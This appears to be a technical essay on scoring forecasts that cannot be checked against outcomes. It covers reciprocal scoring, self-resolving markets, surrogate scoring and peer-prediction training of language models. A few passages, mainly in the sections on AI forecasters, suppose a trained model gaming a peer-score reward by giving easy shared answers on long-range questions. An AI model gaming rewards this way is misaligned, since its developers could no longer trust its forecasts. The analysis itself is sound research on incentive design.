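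The two groups did differ on AI, which progressed faster than either expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The benchmarks test models on competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading long passages.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
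|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models would raise all four results, so they are far from independent and count as little more than one surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar surprise in an earlier exercise by Jacob Steinhardt, in which AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark between 2021 and 2023.

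The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more.

Errors like these are a problem for peer scores, which reward participants for predicting a panel's answer even when the whole panel is wrong in the same direction. A participant who predicted the superforecasters' median on MATH perfectly would have had an excellent reciprocal score but a poor forecast.

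The follow-up could have tested directly whether people who predicted others' forecasts well also predicted outcomes well, but the institute's summary does not report a correlation between intersubjective accuracy and accuracy on the 38 questions. The superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the other group but did not forecast outcomes better. Since this compares only two groups, it is weak evidence about individuals.

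The summary reports that accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Even if all 169 people had answered every question, a true correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Luck also affects accuracy on 38 related questions, which makes a weak correlation even harder to detect.

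Intersubjective accuracy could still be related to accuracy on outcomes. If intersubjective accuracy had a correlation of −0.5 with risk estimates, and accuracy on outcomes had none, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy could be as high as 0.87. Only the missing direct comparison between them can show whether they are related.

### From three years to eighty

If the missing correlation turned out to be strong, it would show that people who predict the panel well also tend to predict the truth well on three-year questions. The follow-up suggests why this might be so. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so anyone who predicted the median well was predicting a fairly good estimate. But nobody knows whether the median forecast for extinction by 2100 is any good, so we can't tell whether predicting it takes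 the same skill as predicting the truth.

Short-range questions may also reward forecasters for expecting no change. Individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumes nothing will change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The same algorithm would give extinction a probability of zero in any century, so it can do well over three years without containing any information about the risk over the next eighty.

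Tournaments of short-range questions favour people who expect little to change, and those people may carry the habit over to questions where it is less reliable. This weakens another of Clancy's arguments for trusting the superforecasters. People who worried about AI also gave higher probabilities to unrelated disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The third of participants most concerned about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100 at 0.14%, and the least concerned third put it at 0.01%. Clancy takes this as a sign of general pessimism or optimism. He thinks pessimism is the more likely bias, because pessimists have a reason to become experts on catastrophe, and he sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes should do well in forecasting tournaments.

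Clancy also cites a 2014 project in which experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates implied 2.75 attacks, and one occurred. This is only slight evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because even if the midpoints had been right, there would have been about a one in four chance of one attack or none. Clancy calls the evidence on track records scant. Overall, he thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts.

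More short-range results may not help much, because people who disagree about extinction often agree about the next few years. The participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes will do little to favour either side. The institute later brought together 22 people with more extreme views, one group putting the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Karger, the researchers asked these people how various events by 2030 would change their minds, and even the most informative question was expected to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

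The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and some questions resolve in 2050. The institute plans to compare accuracy over short, medium and longer periods. Karger and colleagues argued before the tournament that it would be worth running even if it improved only forecasts one to five years ahead.

Even the outcome in 2100 may not settle who was right about extinction. Suppose someone thinks the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% are equally likely to be the correct probability. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99% chance that humanity survives the century, and the experts' figure implies 94%. If humanity does survive, her confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise from 50% to just over 51%.

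## Self-resolving prediction markets

A prediction market pays people for improving a shared forecast. In one common form, the organiser announces a starting probability and participants take turns replacing the current probability with their own. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced. The extinction question has no outcome to score against. For such questions, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring each forecast against the market's final forecast. Unlike in reciprocal scoring, where two teams predict each other, later forecasters in this market can learn from earlier ones.

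### How the market works

1. The organiser announces a starting forecast.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with her own research and reports a probability. Nobody reports twice.
3. After each report the market stops with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows whether she is the last.
4. The organiser pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and scores everyone else against the final forecast.

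Let r be the final forecast, q a forecaster's report and q′ the report just before hers. She receives

r × ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − q′)].

This is the logarithmic score with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If r were exactly 1 or 0, she would receive what an ordinary market pays.

In the running example, suppose three honest forecasters report before the market stops.

| Forecaster | Her research | Forecast before | Forecast after |
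|---|---|---|---|
| First | Worrying | 0.100 | 0.229 |
| Second | Reassuring | 0.229 | 0.078 |
| Third | Worrying | 0.078 | 0.184 |

If the last two receive the flat fee, the organiser scores only the first forecaster, who earns

0.184 × ln(0.229 / 0.100) + 0.816 × ln(0.771 / 0.900) = 0.152 − 0.126 = 0.026.

She gains because 0.229 is closer to the final forecast than 0.1 is. When she reported, she expected to earn 0.070 on average. Honest forecasters can also lose. The second forecaster would have lost 0.052 if the organiser had scored her as well, because the third forecaster's research pushed the forecast back up.

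### Steering the final forecast

The final forecaster has seen every earlier report and adds her own research, so her forecast can stand in for the truth. An earlier forecaster expects the final forecast to equal her own honest forecast on average. Later research will probably move it, but she can't predict in which direction. Reporting honestly would therefore be her best strategy if her report had no influence on the final forecast.

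But later forecasters treat her report as evidence, so she may be able to influence their reports. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster believes the probability is 49%, but could have received evidence that justified 99%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing. Under a plain logarithmic score, with nothing subtracted for the previous forecast, an honest report earns about −0.69. If she reports 99%, the next forecaster believes her and she earns about −0.055, because the score is higher when forecasters agree on a probability near 100% than when they agree on one near 50%.

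The same temptation arises in the running example. A forecaster who starts the market and whose research was reassuring expects a score of 0.036 if she reports honestly. If she claims that her research was worrying, her expected score depends on how much independent research follows.

| Later forecasters with independent research | Expected score if honest | Expected score if she lies |
|---|---|---|
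| 0 | 0.036 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.003 |

If nobody adds any research, the final forecast is the 0.229 she invented, and the market pays her for moving towards it. Each independent result moves the final forecast back towards the truth and makes the lie less profitable. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too little research follows their reports to make lying unprofitable.

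Srinivasan and colleagues derive a formula for how many forecasters should receive the flat fee. With the example's numbers it gives 12, and the number rises if each forecaster's research is weaker. An organiser who wanted about 20 scored forecasters in addition to those 12 would stop the market with probability 1/32 after each report.

The number of later results needed also rises as the market's forecast falls. In the example, one is just enough to deter the lie at a forecast of 10%, but it takes four at 1% and eight at 0.1%. Two reassuring reports would move the market from 10% to below 1%. The formula leaves out the current forecast, and no fixed number is enough when the forecast is very low, although the gain from lying becomes tiny too. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives can change steeply very close to 0 or 1, but say there is little practical need for more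 forecasts by then. That doesn't hold for extinction, where the organiser may badly want to know whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and cares only about average winnings, and everyone knows this about the others.
- Everyone has a common prior.
- Different research results lead to different beliefs, so later forecasters can work out from a report what its author found.
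- The research results have conditional independence.
- Everyone's research is at least somewhat informative, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these assumptions, provided enough forecasters are on the flat fee. A forecaster who expects the others to be honest, and to believe her, expects to earn strictly less by lying. If the organiser doesn't know enough about the possible research results to apply the formula, a second formula keeps any gain from lying below whatever small amount the organiser chooses.

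The theorem doesn't rule out uninformative equilibria. If everyone repeats the same forecast, each scored forecaster after the first earns zero, because she hasn't changed the forecast. The first can still profit. If everyone has agreed on 1%, she earns 0.071 for moving the forecast from 10% to 1%, while an honest first forecaster earns 0.048 on average. Nobody gains by breaking the agreement. A worried forecaster who raised the forecast from 1% to 2.6% would lose 0.007, because the final forecast would still be 1%. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to report the opposite of what they believe, though Srinivasan and colleagues think people are extremely unlikely to coordinate on it.

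Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents a worse kind of collusion. If the organiser scored each forecaster against the person four places later, forecasters could alternate between reporting 0% and 100%, and each would earn an unlimited amount. Each forecaster's score is measured from the previous forecaster's report, so when everyone is scored against the same final forecast, the intermediate reports cancel out of the total. In a market that starts at 10%, the scores can't add up to more than 2.3 points, however many people take part.

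That limit on costs also limits the rewards for research, which is free in the model. In the example, the first forecaster's research earns her 0.048 points on average, so research that costs $50 pays for itself only if each point is worth at least $1,050. That is about twice what the truth serum required and less than a sixth of what the 2005 method required. But once the forecast falls to 1%, the same research earns about a ninth as much. An ordinary market with the logarithmic score has the same weakness.

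### When later forecasters share evidence

Conditional independence fails when later forecasters rely on the same evidence as earlier ones. Suppose all three forecasters in the example have read the same worrying article and done no other research. If each treats the article as new evidence, that one article raises the forecast from 0.1 to 0.229, then to 0.441 and then to 0.678. The first forecaster earns 0.51, nearly 20 times what she earned before, because the others counted her evidence again.

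If the forecasters realised they had all read the same article, they would leave the forecast at 0.229. But shared evidence also weakens the protection against steering, which depends on how many independent results follow a report, not how many people. Ten later forecasters who have all read one article provide only one independent result, and a market at 1% needs four. Copies of a single language model would be an extreme case of shared evidence.

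Long-range questions break the independence assumption even if no two forecasters share a source. In the model, enough research would eventually show whether the event will happen. But research today can't show whether humanity will survive until 2100, because that partly depends on things that haven't happened yet. It can only reveal present conditions, such as how well governments are prepared for a pandemic. Two forecasters who study those conditions will tend to reach similar results whether or not humanity survives, so their results aren't independent given the outcome. The market might still work if the final forecaster understood present conditions well, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

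### Markets in the laboratory

Experiments have tested an older, simpler kind of self-resolving market, in which people trade as often as they like and the closing price determines what everyone earns. Traders in such a market might ignore the question and try to guess one another's guesses. John Maynard Keynes saw similar behavior in the stock market, which he compared to a beauty contest where people try to anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

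In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) argued that this might not happen. Traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be sure they share. They may therefore end up answering it as if the truth would determine their pay.

To test this, they recruited six people for ten rounds of trading. In each round they randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups bet on the proportion of black balls in the same virtual urn. Participants received the results of five random draws, one a minute, and the market closed at an unannounced time one to two minutes after the last draw. The organisers rewarded bets that moved the price towards the true proportion in the ordinary market, and towards the closing price in the self-resolving one. Participants started with £10 and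 could win or lose money.

The self-resolving markets' closing prices were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary markets. Most of the difference came from one round, in which 28% of the balls were black but the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the ordinary ones. Prices were equally volatile in both.

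Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that 20 markets are too few for statistical conclusions. In interviews two days later, four of the six participants could clearly explain how the two kinds of market differed. One said it wasn't clear what to do in the self-resolving market except bet on the evidence and assume others were doing the same. But the instructions had described the closing price as the market's judgment in light of the draws, which may have encouraged participants to think this way.

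Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) ran a larger follow-up, published under the same main title, *Self-resolving information markets*. It again used urns and found that the two kinds of market had practically equivalent average accuracy. Participants were recruited on Prolific and traded with play money, with a small bonus for the most successful trader. According to Lehmann, very few passed the comprehension check. If participants didn't know that the closing price determined their scores, they had no reason to trade differently.

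The earlier *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) used questions about real events to compare an ordinary market with three kinds whose payments depended on their own prices. Those three did almost as well as the ordinary market, and trading was very similar except in the last few hours. But the study had only 78 participants, and Lehmann points out that on yes-or-no questions the self-resolving markets did no better than chance. The ordinary market was not clearly better than guessing either, so the participants may have had little knowledge for any of the markets to draw on.

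### A bubble with nothing underneath

Lehmann's main objection is that a self-resolving market is a bubble without a fundamental value. In an ordinary market, someone who knows that the price is wrong can bet against it and profit once the outcome is known. In a self-resolving market, she profits only if other traders come to agree with her before the market closes. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply that stock markets also have no final event that reveals what a share is worth, yet traders still pay attention to how companies are doing. But shareholders can receive dividends, which give a share some value even if nobody wants to buy it, while the value of a contract in a self-resolving market depends entirely on the closing price.

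The urn experiments were a mild test of this objection, because the evidence was easy to interpret and nobody had a reason to push the price in a particular direction. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams themselves suggest that participants could stop answering the question honestly at the slightest sign of manipulation. A market on the risks of AI, for example, would probably attract people who want the published number to be high or low.

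The 2023 design fixes part of the problem. Each person reports only once, so nobody can push the price up and then sell, and repeating the current forecast earns nothing. But forecasters still gain from honesty only if later forecasters are honest too. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that the organiser could ensure this by putting enough trusted forecasters at the end. The person just before them then has a reason to be honest because she can expect an honest final forecast, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier forecaster. The organiser would need to know whom to trust, and the trusted forecasters would need to do their own research for a flat fee.

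No one appears to have published a test of the 2023 design, with people or language models. Srinivasan and colleagues called such tests the most important next step. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) considered using the design in a system that would reward groups for showing their reasoning, where it might determine how relevant one claim is to another. They concluded that the design guarantees truthful reports only if participants share a common prior, and that their setting might not satisfy its assumptions. They thought it might still be useful without that guarantee.

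## Surrogate scoring and occasional checks against outcomes

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets treat other people's forecasts as if they were the truth, so a forecaster's score is wrong whenever those forecasts are. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) proposed adjusting each score so that these errors cancel out on average, which an organiser can do if they know how often the peers' answer is wrong.

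### Correcting for a reference that is sometimes wrong

Let y be the true answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let z be a reference answer taken from the peers. The reference has two error rates: e₀ is the chance that z is 1 when y is 0, and e₁ is the chance that z is 0 when y is 1. If S(p, y) is any proper score for a forecast p, the surrogate score is

R(p, 1) = [(1 − e₀) × S(p, 1) − e₁ × S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when the reference is yes, and

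R(p, 0) = [(1 − e₁) × S(p, 0) − e₀ × S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when it is no.

Suppose both error rates are 0.2, a forecaster reports 0.7, and S is the Brier penalty, so that lower is better.

| | Reference is yes | Reference is no | Average if the event happens | Average if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty against the reference, uncorrected | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Surrogate penalty | −0.043 | 0.623 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

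If the event happens, the reference is yes 80% of the time, so her average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, exactly what she would have received against the outcome. Without the correction, a forecaster who believes the probability is q does best to report 0.2 + 0.6q. Someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance would report about 21%.

The correction makes individual scores much noisier, because the organiser divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁, which is small when the reference is poor. Liu and colleagues create the reference by picking a peer at random and tossing a weighted coin, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time. In the rare-event example, an honest peer's forecast becomes a yes 19% of the time if the event is coming and 9% if it isn't, so the organiser divides by about 0.1. A reassured forecaster who reports 0.031 then gets a penalty of 8.6 if the reference is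 yes and −0.85 if it is no. Her average penalty is still correct, but measuring a given forecast's average penalty to the same precision takes about a hundred times as many questions as with real outcomes.

### Estimating the error rates from agreement

The organiser has no outcomes from which to measure the error rates, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often peers agree. For each question, the organiser turns three peers' forecasts into yes-or-no answers. Across many questions, the organiser then counts how often one peer's answer is yes, how often two peers both have a yes, and how often all three do. If a share π of the events happen, and a peer's answer is yes with probability u when the event happens and v when it doesn't, those three frequencies are

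πu + (1 − π)v, πu² + (1 − π)v² and πu³ + (1 − π)v³.

There are three equations and three unknowns. If the frequencies are 38%, 22% and 15.9%, then π is 0.3, u is 0.8 and v is 0.2, which makes both error rates 0.2. Counting agreement among four or more peers adds no further information.

The same frequencies would also arise if 70% of the events happened and the peers were wrong 80% of the time. To choose between the two explanations, the organiser has to know whether more or less than half of the events happen. Knowing this also removes the relabelling equilibrium. If everybody else reverses their answers, the organiser estimates error rates of 0.8, and the formula still gives an honest forecaster the right score on average. But if the organiser is wrong about whether more than half of the events happen, the formula rewards everyone for reversing their forecasts.

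Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough similar questions and enough people, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. If the peers' answers carry no information, the two error rates add up to 1 and the organiser pays nothing, so forecasters earn nothing by all giving the same answer to every question. The proof assumes conditional independence and that each person uses the same strategy on every question.

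### When peers share their mistakes

Suppose everybody reads the same news sources, which point to the wrong answer on 10% of questions. Each peer also departs from those sources on 12.5% of questions, independently of the others. Each peer is still wrong 20% of the time, but the peers now agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. The three equations therefore give error rates of 12.5% instead of 20%.

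With those rates, the surrogate penalty for a forecast of 0.7 averages 0.13 if the event happens and 0.45 if it doesn't, instead of 0.09 and 0.49. A forecaster would get the same penalties if the organiser scored her against what the news sources suggest. If she notices that the sources are wrong about a question, she does badly by reporting her true belief. For example, if she is 90% sure the event will happen and the sources point to no, reporting 0.9 gives her an average penalty of 0.81, while reporting 0 gives her none.

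Conditional independence never holds exactly among real forecasters, so the practical question is how much its failure matters.

### Tests on real forecasts

Liu, Wang and Chen's 2022 journal version of *Surrogate Scoring Rules* tested the method on 14 datasets of human judgments about questions with known answers. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting contest, and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The other seven were MIT datasets from research on the surprisingly popular rule. Each dataset had 44 to 203 questions and 20 to 3,086 participants.

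The researchers gave each person a surrogate score without using the outcomes, then compared it with her true Brier score. The correlation between the two was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets. They also tested proxy scoring and three of the multi-question schemes, and none of these reached that level in as many sets. About 40% of the people in the top 10% by surrogate score were also in the top 10% by true score, while chance would give 10%.

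The surrogate scores were biased in practice. A forecaster with a true penalty of 0.25, the penalty for always answering 50%, typically had a surrogate penalty of about 0.19. Shared mistakes could explain this, since a forecaster who makes the same mistakes as her peers scores better when judged against their forecasts than against the truth. The method also needs a lot of data. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell, and proxy scoring did better than surrogate scoring at the highest levels of correlation.

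None of these people was trying to earn a surrogate score. The tests show that peer scores can identify accurate forecasters who are already trying to be right, but they don't show that paying people by peer score would make them accurate. The crowd was also a good reference for most of the real forecasts, because a majority vote was right on at least 86% of the questions in every Good Judgment and Hybrid set. Agreeing with the majority is a good sign of skill when the majority is nearly always right.

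### Choosing whom to listen to

An organiser can also use peer scores to decide whose forecasts to combine, without basing anyone's pay on them. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked people by peer score, kept the top 10% (or the top ten people, if that was more) and averaged their forecasts. They tried five peer scores on data from the same three projects. The table shows the results for surrogate scoring as average Brier penalties, halved from the paper's figures to match the scale used so far. "Sharpened" means they also pushed the average towards 0 or 1, because plain averages tend to be too cautious.

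| Forecasts combined | Good Judgment | Hybrid | MIT | All 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.205 | 0.145 |
| Everyone's, sharpened | 0.041 | 0.072 | 0.263 | 0.159 |
| Top forecasters' | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.166 | 0.112 |
| Top forecasters', sharpened | 0.034 | 0.073 | 0.206 | 0.128 |

Selecting people by peer score gave the best result overall and was more reliable than sharpening, which made accuracy much worse on the MIT questions. But on the real forecasts, sharpening everyone's average did about as well as selecting people and needed no peer score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small in the Hybrid data because each person had answered fewer questions. They found no significant difference among the five peer scores, so the surrogate correction may matter less for ranking people than for paying them.

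They also warn against using the method where people's errors are clearly related. Their two examples are forecasters who discuss the questions first and machine predictors trained on similar data with similar methods.

The Replication Markets project applied surrogate scoring to forecasts of whether published scientific claims would hold up. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a plan to give more weight to forecasts with higher surrogate scores, but cautions that without true answers the team could not claim much about whether it had found the real best experts. Replication suits the method because studies from one journal and year are fairly similar before anyone reads them. An organiser can also check an answer by paying for a new experiment, which is not possible for questions about human extinction.

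### Random checks and flat pay

An organiser who can check some answers could score forecasters against the truth on a random sample of questions and pay a flat fee for the rest. Another option is to replace the flat fee with a peer score. It seems natural that the peer score would reduce the number of checks needed, since it uses more information. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that it can do the opposite. (Xi Alice Gao had earlier led the trick-or-treat experiment.)

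The argument builds on a problem in peer grading. Students can grade one another's essays by length, which they can all see without effort, and a peer score can't distinguish the resulting agreement from agreement based on careful reading.

The batch of questions split evenly between nuclear war and asteroids had the same weakness, because forecasters could answer by topic without doing any research. Suppose the topic gives no clue to which events will happen, and the organiser rewards agreement minus chance agreement, comparing each forecaster's answer with the outcome on checked questions and with a peer's answer on the others.

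| What everyone does | Reward on a checked question | Peer score on an unchecked question |
|---|---|---|
| Researches and reports honestly | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Answers by topic | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the research costs the equivalent of 0.009 per question. If unchecked questions earn flat pay, research is worthwhile once the organiser checks 10% of questions, since 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. If unchecked questions earn a peer score instead, the group earns more from honest work than from answering by topic only if the organiser checks about 85%. The peer score rewards forecasters for agreeing with the group, and the checks have to outweigh that reward before they encourage any research.

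Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, flat pay never needs more checks than a peer score. The result covers every scheme they knew of that works without a known prior and for any group of three or more. These schemes include correlated agreement and, with a symmetric scoring rule, the small-group version of the truth serum. The proof requires that the effortless answers form an equilibrium and that they pay at least as well as honesty would if research took no effort and nobody checked. The reward for careful work on checked questions must also outweigh the effort it takes.

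Gao and colleagues report that they used a flat reward with occasional checks for peer grading in a large class over three years and found it effective.

### What the comparison leaves open

The two payment schemes in the theorem have to meet different standards. The organiser checks often enough to make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do under flat pay, and the best-paid equilibrium for everyone under peer scores. An organiser who trusts people to choose honesty when it is one equilibrium among several may need no checks with a peer score, but flat pay always needs some.

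How much the result matters also depends on whether people share a signal that takes no effort to observe. Liu and colleagues assume they don't, and say that if they did, no scheme could guarantee truthful forecasts without access to the truth, so the two papers agree on the theory. But Gao and colleagues' assumption that people do share such a signal is more realistic, because everyone can see a forecasting question's topic, date and wording.

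Gao and colleagues describe another way to tie peer scores to checks, a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that arranges students in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and the organiser scores each lower layer against the one above. The incentive to be honest passes down from the top layer, much as it would pass back from trusted forecasters at the end of a self-resolving market, so the honest equilibrium is the only one. Students have to know which layer they are in, and the scheme treats them unequally.

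Gao and colleagues also assume that rewards cost the organiser nothing, as with grades or points. If the rewards are money, fewer checks require larger prizes. In the rare-event example, research that costs $50 earns back its cost under the logarithmic score if each point is worth $1,050 and the organiser checks every question, or $10,500 if the organiser checks one in ten. The average payment is the same, but the forecaster takes on much more risk. They suggest that an organiser might do better by choosing what to check after seeing the reports, for example by checking more when everyone agrees.

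Heavy fines for wrong answers are a poor way to reduce the number of checks. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) points out that when checks are noisy, an honest person can fail one by chance and be fined. A single outcome is a very noisy check on a probability, since events correctly forecast at 10% still happen one time in ten. The paper's schemes for noisy checks use proper scoring rules instead of heavy fines.

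### Mixing the two rewards for AI forecasters

Developers of AI forecasters can check answers easily, because thousands of short-range questions resolve every year. But while a person who knows that one question in ten will be checked has a reason to work on all ten, a model in training learns only from the checks that take place. On the other nine questions, every sampled answer gets the same flat reward, so the model doesn't change. Its forecasts on those questions improve only if what it learned from the checked ones carries over.

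The main argument for mixing the two rewards is that a peer score gives the model something to learn from on the unresolved questions. The main objection is that the model might learn to give easy shared answers. Outcome rewards on the resolved questions discourage this only if the model treats all questions alike, and the example above suggests that even then they might have to cover most of the questions. A model could learn to tell the two kinds apart, since a question about 2100 is easy to recognise. It could then forecast next month's events carefully and still repeat the panel's usual answer about the end of the century.

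Outcomes can also improve the peer score. A developer could measure the error rates on resolved questions, rather than infer them from agreement, and use them in the surrogate formula for unresolved ones. In the example with misleading news sources, this would give the correct rate of 20% instead of 12.5%. It would not help the forecaster who knows that the sources are wrong about a particular question, because her best report would still be 0. For catastrophes such as human extinction, the developer also could not measure e₁, the chance that the panel misses an event that is coming, because there are no past cases in which the event happened.

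Developers can test a mixed reward before relying on it. They could hide the outcomes of half of their resolved questions, train one model on the other half alone, and train a second model on that half plus a peer score for the hidden ones. They could then compare both models' forecasts with the hidden outcomes, and with the outcomes of questions neither model had seen, to check whether the peer score had made the second model more accurate or only closer to its peers.

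## Training language models on how well their answers predict each other

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a language model using only a peer score, without outcomes or correct answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer twice, first from the question alone and then after reading a different participant's answer. An answer scores well if reading it helps the expert predict the other answers.

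The expert can be far weaker than the participants, despite its name. In the training experiment, it had 135 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while each participant had 8 billion.

### How the score works

Each score involves a source, the participant whose answer earns the score, and a target, the participant whose answer the expert has to predict.

1. Each participant answers the question on its own.
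2. The expert reads three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, then the new question with the source's answer. The program calculates the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact answer.
3. The program repeats the calculation with all of the source's answers left out.
4. The source receives ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).
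5. The program does this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up each participant's scores.

The expert is a language model, so it gives a probability to every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that appear in the target's answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the expert never has to write out a prediction. The method can therefore score answers that contain several hundred words of reasoning, even though two such answers would never match word for word.

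In the rare-event example, each answer is a single word. An expert with the right prior gives "worrying" a probability of 0.35 before it receives the source's answer. The probability rises to 0.414 if that answer is "worrying" and falls to 0.315 if it is "reassuring".

| Source's answer | Score if the target said "worrying" | Score if the target said "reassuring" |
|---|---|---|
| "Worrying" | +0.169 | −0.104 |
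| "Reassuring" | −0.104 | +0.052 |

A worried participant expects to earn 0.009 by being honest and to lose 0.013 by saying "reassuring". Across both kinds of signal, honest participants average 0.0048, which is the mutual information between their reports.

The expert also reads the question, which helps prevent models from being rewarded for answering by topic without doing any research. An expert that has learned this pattern can predict the target's answer from the topic, so the source's answer adds nothing to the prediction and scores zero.

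The loophole reopens if the expert doesn't notice that participants always give the same answer. If everyone always says "reassuring" but the expert still expects honest reports, each participant earns 0.052 every time, more than ten times what honesty earns. The 2005 method had the same weakness. Here the expert has only three earlier questions to learn how participants behave from.

### The version for three people

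The scoring rule comes from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023). In one of its examples, Bob and Carol grade a paper, and Alice predicts Carol's mark before and after seeing Bob's. Alice is the expert, Bob the source and Carol the target. The organiser chooses at random which grader is the source, so both have a reason to be honest.

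Alice receives the sum of the logarithmic scores of her two predictions, and Carol receives nothing. Bob receives the score of Alice's improved prediction minus three times the score of her initial one. The payments add up to twice the improvement in Alice's prediction. On average, that is twice the information that Bob's and Carol's marks share beyond what Alice already knew, and lying can only reduce it. The group therefore earns more in total when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium, except those where people consistently relabel their answers. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior or have a batch of similar questions.

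Qiu and colleagues extended the rule to any number of participants and experts, and subtracted the initial score only once. They say this makes the score steadier but gives up the guarantee about the group's total. It also leaves the experts with a bad incentive. In their design, an expert receives the sum of the two logarithmic scores, which in the example averages −1.29 when the participants are honest. If the participants always give the same answer, the expert can predict it perfectly and receive a higher score of zero.

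That didn't affect the experiments, because nobody trained the expert. It would matter if developers trained experts and participants together, which Qiu and colleagues list as future work in their conference talk. Schoenebeck and Yu designed a second rule, which rewards the target when the source's answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. They suggest this version may be more robust when a machine-learning algorithm serves as the expert, but the 2026 experiments used the version that rewards the source.

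### Two theorems

The first theorem in the 2026 paper assumes that participants and experts have a common prior about one another's answers, though the scoring program doesn't need this prior as an input. Under that assumption, honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher reward. The paper states the claim about rewards for every agent, but its proof covers only participants. The claim fails for experts, because an expert gains from unanimous answers.

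The proof relies on the same principle as the mutual-information schemes, and it too allows relabelling equilibria to tie with honesty. If all the models on a panel swap true and false in the same way, they can earn as much reward as an honest panel once the expert has adjusted to the swap.

The second theorem drops the common prior. Each participant and expert can have its own, as long as all the priors are independent draws from one population. Two limits apply. Let I₀ be the most that one participant's answer can change the logarithm of another answer's probability, and L₀ the most that two priors can disagree about the logarithm of an answer's probability. With |A| possible answers, the theorem asks for at least

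16 × (I₀ + L₀) / ε × ln[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ]

participants, and the same number of experts. Then, with probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε on average by lying when the others are honest. The program also has to average the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

If the priors in the rare-event example disagree by a factor of up to 1.5, L₀ is 0.41, while I₀ is 0.17 as in the table. Either kind of participant loses about 0.02 by lying, so ε has to be about that small. For a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives roughly 1,900 participants and 1,900 experts. (The proof refers to a condition with ε squared, which would require far more.) Smaller panels may still work, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But the theorem guarantees nothing for the training experiment, which had only four participants and one expert. The participants were also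 copies of one model, which are hardly independent draws from a population.

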